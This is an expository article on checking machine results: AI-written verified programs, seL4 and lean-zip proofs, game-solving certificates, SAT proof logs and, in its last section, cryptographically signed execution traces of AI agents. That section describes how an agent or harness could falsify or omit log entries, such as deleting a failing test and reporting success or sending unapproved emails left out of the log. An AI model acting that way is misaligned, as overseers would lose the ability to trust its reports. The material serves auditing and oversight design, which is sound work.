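Proofs about real code are harder partly because computers store numbers in a fixed number of bits. Integers in the Dafny example have no upper limit, but in Rust, q + 1 could become too large for its variable, so the proof must rule that out. This is easy for division because the invariant implies that q never exceeds x, so q fits in any variable that can hold x. In a program with several nested loops, finding and proving such bounds can take a lot of work.

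### When the model writes the specification

People who want software usually start from a description in English, so someone has to turn it into a formal specification. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do this by running three of them on all 161 tasks in the CLEVER benchmark. Under the original rules, the best result was 59 tasks solved, up from one the year before.

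Errors in the benchmark caused most of the remaining failures. The audit found errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and CLEVER's authors agreed with every finding. In 15 cases, the specification used "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". If P means that the input is valid, for instance, no program can satisfy "P and Q" on an invalid input. Two other tasks required settling open conjectures, including the Collatz conjecture.

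The agents often proved programs correct against the faulty specifications anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 34 cases. As with division, a program can be validly proved to meet a faulty specification, especially if the mistake makes the specification weaker.

Sosso and colleagues also gave credit when an agent's own specification was a reasonable reading of the English. By that standard, Claude wrote a specification, program and proof for 151 of the 157 feasible tasks. The agents themselves judged whether the specifications were reasonable, though the researchers inspected Claude's work and found its judgements reliable.

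A specification can describe the right results and still leave out something important, such as speed. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) built an agent that wrote verified Dafny programs for 56.4% of 250 competition problems with given specifications. They then translated its programs for the easy and medium problems into Python and ran the original competition tests. None of the 127 verified programs gave a wrong answer, but only 38 passed, while 83 ran out of time and 6 ran out of memory. Dafny's slow translation into Python explains some of these failures, but the agent had also chosen slow algorithms that were easier to verify. *P³* (2026) also notes that agents sometimes meet the specifications in Verina with programs whose running time grows exponentially.

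The division program has this problem too. Dividing 10^20 by 1 requires 10^20 passes, which would take more than 3,000 years at a billion passes per second. The program is correct, and its specification completely defines the results but doesn't limit how long the program may take.

### The seL4 kernel

Long before AI could write proofs, researchers showed that this method worked on a real operating system kernel, seL4. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, according to Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed it. People wrote 200,000 lines of proof in Isabelle to show that 7,500 lines of the C behave as a formal specification describes. The proof did not cover the assembly or the startup code.

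The work was a worthwhile way to find bugs. Student projects and a port to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before the main verification began. The proof effort uncovered another 144. Many of these were simple typos or misreadings of the specification, but some could crash the kernel or make it insecure.

The team later proved security properties, including that seL4 can prevent one program from learning another's secrets. But Klein and colleagues (2014) warn in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that this theorem doesn't rule out every leak. As with the slow division program, a proof covers timing only if the model includes time. Their formal model leaves out time and most detail about the processor's caches, so the proof can't show that a program won't learn a secret from how long an operation takes. Klein and colleagues also assume that devices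 can't write directly to memory.

### A verified version of zlib

zlib is a very widely used compression library. In early 2026, AI agents built a Lean version of it, lean-zip, in a project led by Kim Morrison. According to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), the work took about two months and about 660 sessions with Claude Code. One of the main theorems in April, `zlib_decompressSingle_compress`, covers every array of bytes d that is smaller than 2^30 bytes (one gibibyte) and every compression level k from 0 to 255:

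decompress(compress(d, k)) = ok d

Here "ok" means decompression finishes without an error, and the d after it means the result is exactly the original data. By June, the theorem had a new form in which the caller chooses the size limit.

By itself, this theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller than the original. A "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it, if the decompressor did the same. The actual library also passed zlib's test suite and has theorems about other parts of the process, so it doesn't just copy its input. The theorem also doesn't cover files that didn't come from lean-zip's own compressor, such as a malicious file from the internet.

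*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment in April in which an outside programmer had a Claude agent look for bugs in lean-zip. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't give up if it learned the code was verified. Claude then ran the library on generated inputs more than 105 million times over about 19 hours. It found no memory errors in the Lean code itself, an impressive result for a kind of software that has had such errors for decades. But it found two faults in parts that the proofs didn't cover.

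One bug was in lean-zip's code for opening ZIP archives. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and lean-zip requested that much memory without comparing the number with the actual size of the file. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes could crash the program. Nobody had proved any theorem about this part of the library or specified how it should handle a false size.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs use. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes, 24 of them for bookkeeping. But it did the addition with 64-bit numbers, which wrap around to 0 at 2^64, so if n was 2^64 − 1, the sum came out as 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and copied in however much data the file contained, overwriting whatever came next in memory. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 at the time.

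Neither fault makes the theorem false, because it covers only compression and decompression and assumes that the runtime carries them out correctly.

### What a proof costs

*Verification burden* is the effort of proving a program correct divided by the effort of writing it with ordinary testing. A burden of 10 means the proof takes ten times as much effort. Effort can be measured in hours, money or tokens, but the ratio means little unless both measurements use the same unit.

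Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20, or about 9 times as much effort. Much of the proof effort went into general tools. Only 11 person-years were specific to seL4, which is 5 times the effort spent on the kernel. The team estimated that if they did a similar project again, the proof would take 6 person-years and the kernel 2, reducing the ratio to 3.

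Proofs have since become much cheaper in absolute terms. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, estimates that seL4's proof took half a person-day per line of code. Serbanuta and colleagues' main run cost $1,792, or about five cents per line. This comparison isn't fair, because a kernel is much harder to verify than short, separate functions. But proofs are also getting cheaper on the same tasks. When a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, tried each theorem first and Opus 5.5 took over only where it failed, the recorded cost of the whole benchmark fell to $643. On a sample of ten theorems, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none in 43 attempts, while Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at most settings for about 50 cents to a dollar each.

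An ImperialViolet post reports a similar result from ordinary programming. The blogger wrote a decoder for the Zstandard compression format in Lean. The format's documentation gives three sample tables for testing one part of the decoder. Several AI models could instead prove that every table the code builds has the properties the decoder needs, such as the correct size. The proofs took about 20 minutes and a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription, although the models had to change some of the code to make the proofs easier.

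None of this shows that the verification burden has fallen, because AI has also made programs cheaper to write. If both costs fall tenfold, the ratio stays the same. Serbanuta and colleagues report what the proofs cost but not what the programs, which came with the benchmark, would have cost to write. Lean's presentation quotes Son Ho, who works on verifying Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt, as saying that his team verifies code faster than it can write it. This is one person's remark about one project rather than a measurement, but taken literally, it could mean a burden below 1, at least in time.

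These figures also leave out maintenance. Adding one feature to seL4 changed less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year of new proof work, because the feature broke assumptions throughout the kernel. AI may help a lot with this work, since repairing proofs is often routine. Lean's presentation describes a project to verify the borrow checker, a safety check in the programming language Move, in which Claude did much of the proof repair. The project took 27 working days instead of an estimated five to six months, though people still had to come up with the new proof strategies. ImperialViolet expresses less confidence that this will carry over to large systems, where a change to one strong property can affect everything that depends on it.

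Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that cheap proofs would shift the difficulty to writing the right specification, and the results since then mostly support this. A proof in VeriContest now costs about a dollar, which would pay for perhaps a minute of an expert's time to read the specification. The median VeriContest specification is 26 lines long and the median program is 33, so reading the specification instead of the program saves about seven lines, compared with 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem.

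## How can the result of a game-tree search be checked?

The rules of a board game fix which moves are legal and who wins, so they serve as the specification that programmers have to write themselves for other software. If a program searches billions of positions and reports that the first player can force a win, anyone who wants to check this without repeating the search needs a certificate.

*The fundamental theorem of finite games* (Hamkins, 2025) states that in a two-player game that always ends and involves no chance or hidden information, either one player has a winning strategy or both have strategies that guarantee at least a draw. A claim about which of these holds is therefore either true or false.

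### A strategy as a certificate

Take a pile of four stones. Two players take turns removing one or two stones, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The first player can win like this:

- Take one stone, leaving three.
- If the opponent takes one, take the remaining two.
- If the opponent takes two, take the last one.

This is a *strategy tree*. It gives one move for each of the winner's turns and covers every legal reply by the opponent. A checker follows each line and confirms that the moves are legal and that the line ends in a win. The game can go five ways, but the tree contains only two of them. It omits the other three, in which the first player chooses differently at some point, because one winning move at each turn is enough to prove the win.

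The checker has to generate the opponent's legal replies itself. If it relied on the prover's list, a prover could get a false claim of a win accepted by leaving out the reply that refutes it.

Suppose every position offers three moves and every game lasts four moves. There are then 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible games, and a winning strategy for the first player covers 1 × 3 × 1 × 3 = 9 of them.

Some games end with a score, and proving the exact score under best play takes two strategies. One guarantees the first player at least that score, and the other lets the second player hold the first to at most that score. Each covers nine games. They have one game in common, the one in which both players follow their strategies, so the total is 9 + 9 − 1 = 17. For b moves per position and d moves per game, the number is

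b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding d/2 up and down. The usual reference is Knuth and Moore (1975), in *An Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning*, though the Chessprogramming wiki credits Michael Levin with the result in 1961. Alpha-beta is the standard method for searching game trees, and it gets down to this number only if it always tries the best move first.

If the game lasted 40 moves, there would be about 12 quintillion possible games, and a winning strategy would cover only about 3.5 billion of them. But the strategy still grows exponentially, tripling with every two extra moves. The certificate for a serious board game may therefore be too large for any disk, unlike Cole's pair of numbers, which fits on one line.

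### Checkers, Othello and small Go boards

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues proved in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that the game is a draw with best play, after a project that began in 1989. They worked backward from the end of the game, computing the result of every position with one piece, then two, and so on up to ten. This method, called *retrograde analysis*, produced tables of 39 trillion positions, which they compressed to 237 gigabytes. They also searched forward from the opening position until every line needed for the proof reached the tables.

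"Checkers Is Solved" (2007) reports storing only the top of its proof tree, about ten million positions, because the complete tree would have taken up many tens of terabytes. A user who reaches the bottom of the stored tree has to run the solver again, which took about two minutes in 2007. Anyone can check a few lines of play this way, but at that speed a full check would take one computer nearly 40 years.

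The tables need checking too, and a table can be wrong even if every entry is consistent with its neighbours. Consistency means that a position is marked as a win if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. If two positions lead only to each other, a table can mark one as a win and the other as a loss and still be consistent, although play would never end. Recording the number of moves to the win solves this problem, because that number must fall as the winner makes progress. The checkers tables record only wins, losses and draws, so a sceptic would have to redo the retrograde analysis.

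Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a wrong result 40 moves into the game would almost certainly not change the overall value. The argument is reasonable for accidents such as a corrupted file, because a player usually has other good moves. It is less reassuring for a systematic bug, and it doesn't apply to a prover that can choose where to put an error to get a particular answer.

Othello is far larger, with about 10^28 positions. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) showed that it is also a draw. Takizawa listed 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares, used the Othello program Edax to estimate the result of each, and selected 2,587 whose predicted results, if correct, would prove the game a draw. To prove those predictions, a modified version of Edax searched to the end of the game from about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, examining about 1.5 × 10^18 positions in total.

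Takizawa published the code and the results. A third party can recompute how the 1.5 billion results combine into a draw, and can rerun Edax to check any of them. At the reported speed, checking an average result takes about half a minute on a single 3 GHz core, but checking all of them would take about 1,300 years. If many results were wrong, spot checks would quickly reveal it. If only one were wrong, a random sample of a million would have about a 1 in 1,500 chance of including it. Rerunning Edax also wouldn't expose a bug in Edax, so a different solver would make a better test.

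Go has been solved only on small boards, and the answer can depend on details of the rules. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) examines a rule that forbids recreating any earlier board position. Most earlier solvers used a simpler repetition rule, under which Black wins all 28 points of a 4×7 board. Under the stricter rule, Black wins by only 12 points. Both results can be correct, but a proof under one rule does not establish the result under the other.

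The stricter rule also makes it risky to reuse part of a proof. In many games, a position reached by two routes needs only one proof, but under this rule a move may be legal after one route and illegal after the other. Kharma and Schintke prove that reuse is safe under certain conditions, mainly that the winner's moves don't recreate a board from the new route and that the loser gains no new moves. The proof still holds if some of the loser's moves become illegal, because the loser then has fewer options. Reusing proofs this way made their search about 6,000 times smaller. They released the solver, with the command and outcome of every run, so others can repeat the searches.

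### Engine evaluations and playing records

A game engine usually can't search to the end of the game, so it looks some number of moves ahead, estimates how good each resulting position is, and works back from those estimates to choose a move. An accurate log of the search shows which positions the engine examined, but the conclusion still rests on the estimates. *Massively Parallel Proof-Number Search for Impartial Games and Beyond* (2025) instead treats a position's value as unknown until the lines searched so far determine it. A win remains unproved if even one of the opponent's replies ends in an estimate.

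Takizawa found that even positions that look completely lopsided can't be treated as exceptions. Much of the Othello computation went into positions that seemed clearly won or lost, and some of these took a very long time to settle. Takizawa suspects that Edax misjudges positions unlike those in real games. A proof has to deal with such positions because it must cover bad moves as well as good ones.

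A strong playing record is also evidence, but its value depends on the opponents. A program that plays imperfectly can win thousands of games if no opponent finds the line that beats it. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reports that the top-ranked player Shin Jin-seo defeated the Go engine KataGo in July 2026. The defeat doesn't prove that KataGo made a mistake, since even a perfect player can lose from a losing position.

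*Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) compares a hand-built neural network with the correct result of every position in two chess endgames, found by retrograde analysis. The researchers had no such solution for two games on standard boards, so they had only statistics.

Estimates are still useful for deciding where to search. Schaeffer and colleagues first assumed that positions with high enough scores were wins and positions with low enough scores were losses. They proved the result on that assumption, then repeatedly made the threshold stricter until the proof no longer depended on the scores. Kharma and Schintke's solver uses a small learned model to choose which lines to try first. On their benchmark positions, the model reduced the size of the search by a factor of 2.8 compared with a simpler rule. A bad model would only have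 slowed the search, because the solver counts a position as settled only once it has a proof.

### When a search finds nothing

Other searches have the same problem when the answer is that something doesn't exist. If a search succeeds, the object it finds is the certificate. *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (2026) divides the numbers from 1 to 207 into five groups so that no group contains two different numbers together with their sum. Anyone can check the five lists, and they are enough to refute a conjecture dating from the 1950s that no such division was possible beyond 196. But showing that 207 is the limit would require ruling out every division of the numbers from 1 to 208 into five groups.

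Researchers often give such problems to a *SAT solver*. They express each problem as a list of conditions called *clauses*, and the solver looks for a way to satisfy all of them. If there is none, the solver can prove it by writing a log of the new clauses it deduced, ending in a contradiction. The annual SAT competition has required such proofs from solvers in its main track since 2016, according to *Apply All, Prove Once* (2026).

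A question studied by the mathematician Issai Schur gives a short example. Colour the numbers from 1 to n red or blue so that a, b and c never all have the same colour when a + b = c (a and b may be equal). For n = 4, it works to make 1 and 4 red and 2 and 3 blue. For n = 5 it is impossible, and these ten clauses are enough to show it:

| Equation | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | (1) 1, 2 not both red | (2) 1, 2 not both blue |
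| 2 + 2 = 4 | (3) 2, 4 not both red | (4) 2, 4 not both blue |
| 1 + 3 = 4 | (5) 1, 3, 4 not all red | (6) 1, 3, 4 not all blue |
| 1 + 4 = 5 | (7) 1, 4, 5 not all red | (8) 1, 4, 5 not all blue |
| 2 + 3 = 5 | (9) 2, 3, 5 not all red | (10) 2, 3, 5 not all blue |

The whole refutation takes two lines in a format called LRAT:

```
11 -1 0 1 4 5 7 10 0
12 0 11 2 3 6 8 9 0
```

The first line adds clause 11, written `-1`, which means that the number 1 is not red. After the `0` comes a list of the clauses to use, in order. The checker proceeds as follows:

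1. To test clause 11, it assumes the opposite, that 1 is red. Clause 1 then makes 2 blue, clause 4 makes 4 red, clause 5 makes 3 blue, and clause 7 makes 5 blue. Now 2, 3 and 5 are all blue, which violates clause 10. So 1 can't be red.
2. Clause 12 is empty, which stands for a contradiction. Clause 11 makes 1 blue, clause 2 makes 2 red, clause 3 makes 4 blue, clause 6 makes 3 red, and clause 8 makes 5 red. Now 2, 3 and 5 are all red, which violates clause 9. No colouring exists.

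An older format, DRAT, lists the new clauses but doesn't identify which earlier ones to use, so the checker has to search for them. An LRAT checker doesn't search, which makes it small enough to verify formally (Philipp, 2026, *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*). Both formats allow some steps that don't follow from the earlier clauses but can't turn a solvable problem into an unsolvable one. With extra steps, a solver can use this to justify assuming that 1 is red, because swapping the two colours never spoils a valid colouring.

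### Proofs too large to keep

*Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) shows that the whole numbers up to 7,824 can be split into two groups so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5 (3² + 4² = 5²), but that the numbers up to 7,825 cannot. The proof of impossibility divides the problem into a million cases, refutes each one, and shows that the cases cover every possibility. Without that last step, a missing case could contain a solution, just as an opponent's reply missing from a game-tree search could defeat a supposedly winning strategy.

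The DRAT proof filled almost 200 terabytes, too much to share. Heule and colleagues instead published 68 gigabytes of data describing the cases, from which others can regenerate the proof in about 13,000 CPU hours. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) used a formally verified checker to check a proof regenerated in a similar way.

*Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) settled Schur's question for five colours by showing that a valid colouring exists up to 160 but not up to 161. The proof takes up more than two petabytes, even compressed, and it too passed a formally verified checker. The checker didn't cover the translation of the problem into clauses, which takes about a dozen lines of code.

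| Result | CPU hours to find | CPU hours to check |
|---|---|---|
| Pythagorean triples, original check | 35,000 | 16,000 |
| Pythagorean triples, verified checker | 35,000 | 83,000 |
| Schur number five, verified checker | 123,000 | 316,000 |

The figures for the verified checkers include converting the proofs into a more detailed format. In both cases, checking took more than twice as much computation as finding the answer, but the certificate meant that nobody had to trust the solvers. In the Schur project, these included thousands of copies of heavily modified software running at once.

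More recent projects don't always leave a proof for others to check. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026) checked each LRAT proof, deleted it, and published only its hash, a short fingerprint of the file. Someone who regenerates the same file can confirm that it matches, but the hash alone doesn't show that the proof was valid. A proof log can also contain steps that the checker doesn't test, which *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (2025) calls "trusted additions". They come from other software that helps guide the search, and an error in that software could rule out a real solution.

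### Searches written by AI

Proof logs make it much safer to let an AI model rewrite a solver. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) describes AutoModSAT, which used language models to change how a solver chooses its next step. Whenever a modified solver reported that no solution existed, it had to supply a DRAT proof. If the checker drat-trim rejected the proof, AutoModSAT discarded that version of the solver.

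Philipp later found soundness defects in three proof checkers, including drat-trim. In the same project, AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote formally verified replacements. On large proofs, their LRAT checker was as fast as the fastest unverified one when both used a single thread. But an early version's specification covered the checking and not the final message, so a deliberately altered copy passed verification even though it printed "verified" whenever it rejected a proof. The agents then extended the correctness proof to cover the step that chooses the message.

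In *Climbing the SkyLadder*, Li and Ganesh (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 design an entire search for a problem from quantum mechanics. The problem concerns *Kochen–Specker sets*. A Kochen–Specker set is a set of directions in three-dimensional space that nobody can label with 0s and 1s so that every three mutually perpendicular directions include exactly one 1 and no two perpendicular directions are both 1. The smallest known set has 31 directions. Two earlier searches, each taking about 12,000 CPU hours, had shown that every such set has at least 24.

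Claude's program ruled out Kochen–Specker sets of 24 vectors in about one CPU hour on a laptop, raising the lower bound to 25. Most of the speed came from a new way of dividing up the problem, by first listing the possible arrangements of perpendicular triples. Checking the result took 46.6 CPU hours. The checkers, which Li and Ganesh's team proved sound in Lean, had to confirm that the list of 1,748,733 arrangements was complete and that none of them could produce a Kochen–Specker set. During development, the checkers twice rejected certificates because of bugs in the code Claude had written to generate them.

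The checkers ran as ordinary compiled programs in many separate jobs, and Li and Ganesh combined the logs to show that every case had passed. Lean's kernel did not check the final bound as a single proof. Li and Ganesh deleted the temporary LRAT files after checking them. The bound therefore also depends on the logs being accurate, unless someone reruns the 103 jobs in the published recheck plan.

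## What does a signed execution trace show, and what does it leave open?

People who check the work of AI agents usually depend on logs, much as they do for Li and Ganesh's bound. Such a log, called an *execution trace*, records the agent's steps, like editing files, running tests or sending emails, with their inputs and outputs. Cryptography can make it very hard to alter this record unnoticed, but it does much less to show that the record was accurate when it was made.

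### A log with three entries

Suppose an agent tries to fix a bug in a program that has 42 tests. One test still fails afterwards, and the log looks like this:

| Entry | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edit line 40 of `parser.py` | File saved |
| 2 | Run the tests | 41 passed, 1 failed |
| 3 | Report to the user | "Bug fixed, but one test fails" |

A *hash function* H turns any data into a short fingerprint, typically 256 bits long. Changing one character gives a completely different fingerprint, and for the functions in common use nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. A *hash chain* feeds each fingerprint into the next:

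h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ entry_i)

The symbol ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, and h₀ is a fixed starting value, such as a string of zeros. So h₁ depends on entry 1, h₂ on entries 1 and 2, and h₃ on all three. Someone then signs h₃ with a secret key. A reader checks the log by recomputing the three hashes from the entries and using the matching public key to confirm that the signature is valid for the recomputed h₃.

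If someone later changes entry 2 to "42 passed", h₂ and h₃ both change, and the signature no longer matches. The forger can overwrite the stored hashes too, but can't sign the new h₃ without the secret key.

Now suppose that the logging software writes a false entry, "42 passed", from the start. It computes the hashes from that entry and signs the last one, and every check succeeds because nothing has changed since the signing. In *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) acknowledge that a valid signature in their proposed log format doesn't guarantee that the contents are true, and that a reader can't detect changes made before signing.

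An incomplete log can also pass verification. The agent could delete the failing test, run the other 41, and report that all tests pass. If the log leaves out the deletion, its hashes and signature are still valid.

Someone reading a log may therefore have four separate questions:

| Question | What it takes to answer |
|---|---|
| Who signed the log? | A signing key that the agent does not hold |
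| Has it changed since? | A hash chain whose last hash has an outside timestamp |
| Is anything missing? | Rules for numbering entries, and a record that the agent doesn't write |
| Did it happen as recorded? | Replay, attested hardware or an independent record |

### Keys and outside timestamps

An agent that holds the signing key can rewrite its log and sign it again. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) would require operators to keep the key in a hardware security module, which signs data without revealing the key. But the module signs whatever it receives, so the agent must not be able to send it arbitrary records.

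The operator can still replace the whole log. A company whose agent caused damage last week could write a more favorable log today and backdate it. To rule this out, the operator has to send the latest hash to an outside service or record while the agent is working, such as a timestamping service, a public append-only list (a *transparency log*) or a blockchain. The log itself can stay private, since the hash is enough to expose a later replacement.

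*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) measured what each layer of protection adds by tampering with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. A bare hash chain caught edits and deletions at nine of the ten, but missed them at the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. In the three-entry example, the signature on h₃ closes this gap. The chain also missed every *fork*, in which an operator keeps two histories with the same beginning and shows them to different people, because each history is a valid chain by itself. Posting hashes to a blockchain exposed all ten forks, because the second history didn't match the posted hashes.

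The protection takes little time or money. Recording an event took about 48 microseconds, and Bindschaedler and colleagues project that posting one hash for every 100 events would cost $2.30 for 100,000 events. Their workloads were mostly synthetic, and they did not test the other kinds of outside timestamp. They think a blockchain is worth using mainly when the parties to a dispute never agreed on an intermediary they both trust.

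An attacker who takes over the machine can still rewrite entries that the operator hasn't posted yet. At one event per second, posting every 100 events leaves up to 100 seconds of history exposed. Posting more often shortens that period, but entries written after the takeover can't be trusted.

Hashes can also form a tree, in which each hash covers two below it, so a reviewer can check one entry without the whole log. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 KB of proof.

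### What the log leaves out

Numbering the entries helps reveal deletions. In Emirdag's scheme, a checker compares each record with its hash, recomputes the link to the previous record, verifies the signature, and confirms that the record's number is one higher than the last. If the numbers jump from 6 to 8, record 7 is missing. But if the logging software never recorded an event, no gap appears, because the next recorded event gets the number the missing one would have had.

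*HANSARD* (2026) describes separate recorders at points an agent can hardly avoid, such as calls to the model, calls to tools and messages to other agents. Each recorder numbers what passes through it and keeps its signing key in protected hardware. If an entry later disappears, it leaves a gap in the numbering, but an action that never reached a recorder leaves no gap.

A log can't prove that it is complete, even if it is signed. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a short proof. Suppose a policy requires a person to approve every email an agent sends outside the company. In one case, the agent sends two approved emails, and its log lists both. In a second case, it also sends a third email without approval and leaves it out of the log. The log is the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict. If that verdict is "all approved",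 it is wrong in the second case. Sending the log's hashes to an outside party doesn't help, because the hashes are the same too.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an invented company whose signed log passes every check and lists three emails, while the mail gateway recorded four. The gateway's record doesn't show whether the agent sent the fourth by another route, the log lost an entry, or a person used the same account.

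Proving that the company broke its policy is easier, because it takes only one email that the records establish the agent sent and that is missing from a complete list of approvals. In the example, such an email had a confirmation from the agent's own chat interface but no approval on the server that grants permissions. Agents often record their own approvals this way, so a confirmation in the agent's log is weak evidence that a person agreed.

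Most existing agent software lacks an independent record. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 frameworks and found that in all of them, only the *harness*, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools, wrote the log. They then added a hash chain to one harness, aider, and made it falsify its log in 28 runs. In half the runs, it left out a reply from the model, and in the other half, it added a sentence the model never wrote. All 28 logs passed the hash chain's check.

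Logs can also omit information without anyone intending to deceive. The widely used harness SWE-agent accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 logs lacked tool calls for this or a similar reason.

Comparing a log with a record kept outside the harness reveals alterations far more reliably than reading the log carefully. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 logs and asked AI models and people to identify the altered ones. One model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals. The researchers tested the comparison with outside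 records on a separate set of runs, using rules they had fixed in advance. It detected 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs.

### Running the steps again

*Replay* means rerunning the recorded steps and comparing the results with the log. In the three-entry example, a checker starts with the original files, makes the recorded edit and runs the tests. If entry 2 falsely records that all 42 tests passed, the rerun shows that some failed.

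Replay can also reveal some omissions. If the agent deleted the failing test without logging it, the checker's copy still has the test, and the rerun shows a failure that isn't in the log. Replay can't reveal an omitted step that doesn't affect any later recorded step, such as an email to a stranger.

Ordinary software is often easy to replay if the log records the files, program versions and settings used. Language models are harder to replay, partly because rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. In standard computer arithmetic, (1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, because the computer rounds 1 + 10^20 to 10^20, but 1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 1.

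Running a model involves billions of additions, and their order can depend on how many requests the server is processing together. Because the sums are rounded, a different order can slightly change the results. If two tokens are nearly tied, that can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then diverge. The same prompt can therefore produce different replies depending on how many other people are using the service, even if the model always picks its most probable next token.

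According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), in September 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab identified these changes in batch size as the main cause. The company rewrote the key operations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. A large model, Qwen3-235B, then gave identical output in 1,000 runs. The new operations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a speed test with the smaller Qwen3-8B.

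Later systems are designed to reduce that overhead. *LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens in the usual fast way, then recomputes them in batches of a fixed shape before releasing them to the user. Only requests that require reproducible output need this second step. *Vosti* (2026) instead verifies in advance that the software for running the model is deterministic. It also notes that the serving systems vLLM and SGLang, as well as the AI company DeepSeek, have adopted similar modes in production.

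Exact reproducibility makes disputes much easier to settle. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that compares independent reruns bit by bit. If honest reruns could differ even slightly, a mismatch would no longer show that someone had cheated.

Arithmetic is probably now a smaller obstacle to replay than getting the same hardware, the model's weights and enough compute. *Vosti*'s guarantee applies to a fixed deployment, so a checker using different hardware may still get different results. Outsiders can't rerun a proprietary model because they don't have its weights (the learned numbers that define the model). Replay also takes roughly as much compute as the original run, though a succinct proof or a dispute over a single step may be able to replace it.

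Calls to external services are also hard to check by replay. A search engine may return different results tomorrow, and a payment shouldn't be repeated just to check that it happened. A checker can use the response stored in the log, but then has to trust that the response is genuine. Even a perfect replay of a model's reply shows only that the model gives this reply to this input, and it will reproduce any mistake the reply contains.

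### Attested hardware

*Attestation* is a way to show which program ran without running it again. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that loads a program and computes its hash. The hardware signs this hash with its own key, and a user compares the signed hash with the hash of the published program.

If the test runner in the example worked this way, the attestation could show that an unmodified copy of the published test runner produced the result "41 passed, 1 failed", but not that the test runner has no bugs or received the right files. People with physical access to such hardware have also found ways to extract secret keys from it, which can let them forge attestations.

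Attestation could also make logs more complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway for an agent's tool calls in protected hardware, so outsiders can confirm that the operator hasn't disabled the gateway's recorder. They haven't built this yet, and the log would still miss actions that bypass the gateway.

### Verifiable Execution Traces

Many people run agents on someone else's computer. The host can replace the model, change its instructions or write messages in the agent's name. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which developers impersonated their own agents for financial gain. The paper's system, VET (Verifiable Execution Traces), is meant to let outsiders detect such tampering without trusting the host.

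Each agent has an *Agent Identity Document* that lists its model and tools, with a method for verifying the output of each. One tool might use attestation and another replay by a committee. To authenticate an output, the host supplies a proof for every component involved. The verifier checks each proof and confirms that the pieces fit together. Grigor and colleagues prove that the combined scheme is sound against any attacker that every component method can withstand.

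Many agents use a model through a company's online service, which doesn't supply proofs. VET handles this with a notary. The host and the notary must set up the encrypted connection together, but only the host can read the messages. The notary then signs a commitment to the transcript. Later the host can reveal the model's reply while hiding its password and private instructions. The host therefore can't invent a response and store it in the log, which was the problem with replaying external services.

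A cheaper method is to send messages through a relay in protected hardware. The relay sees the messages in plain text, so Grigor and colleagues recommend it mainly for public information, such as market prices. They timed both methods with short, fixed-size messages:

| Model | Direct call | Hardware relay | Notary, 1st message | Notary, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.2 s | 2.3 s | 3.3 s | 7.3 s |
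| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 s | 2.0 s | 2.5 s | 6.6 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 s | 4.7 s | 5.3 s | 8.9 s |
| Mistral 3B | 0.8 s | 0.8 s | 1.3 s | 5.9 s |
| Mistral 8B | 0.9 s | 1.1 s | 1.6 s | 6.0 s |

The notary becomes slower as a conversation grows because every call resends the whole conversation. Grigor and colleagues describe the overhead as typically below threefold, but by the 32nd message it was above threefold for four of the five models. They built an agent that makes occasional trades as a demonstration, and a few extra seconds matter little there. The delay would matter more for a coding agent that makes hundreds of calls.

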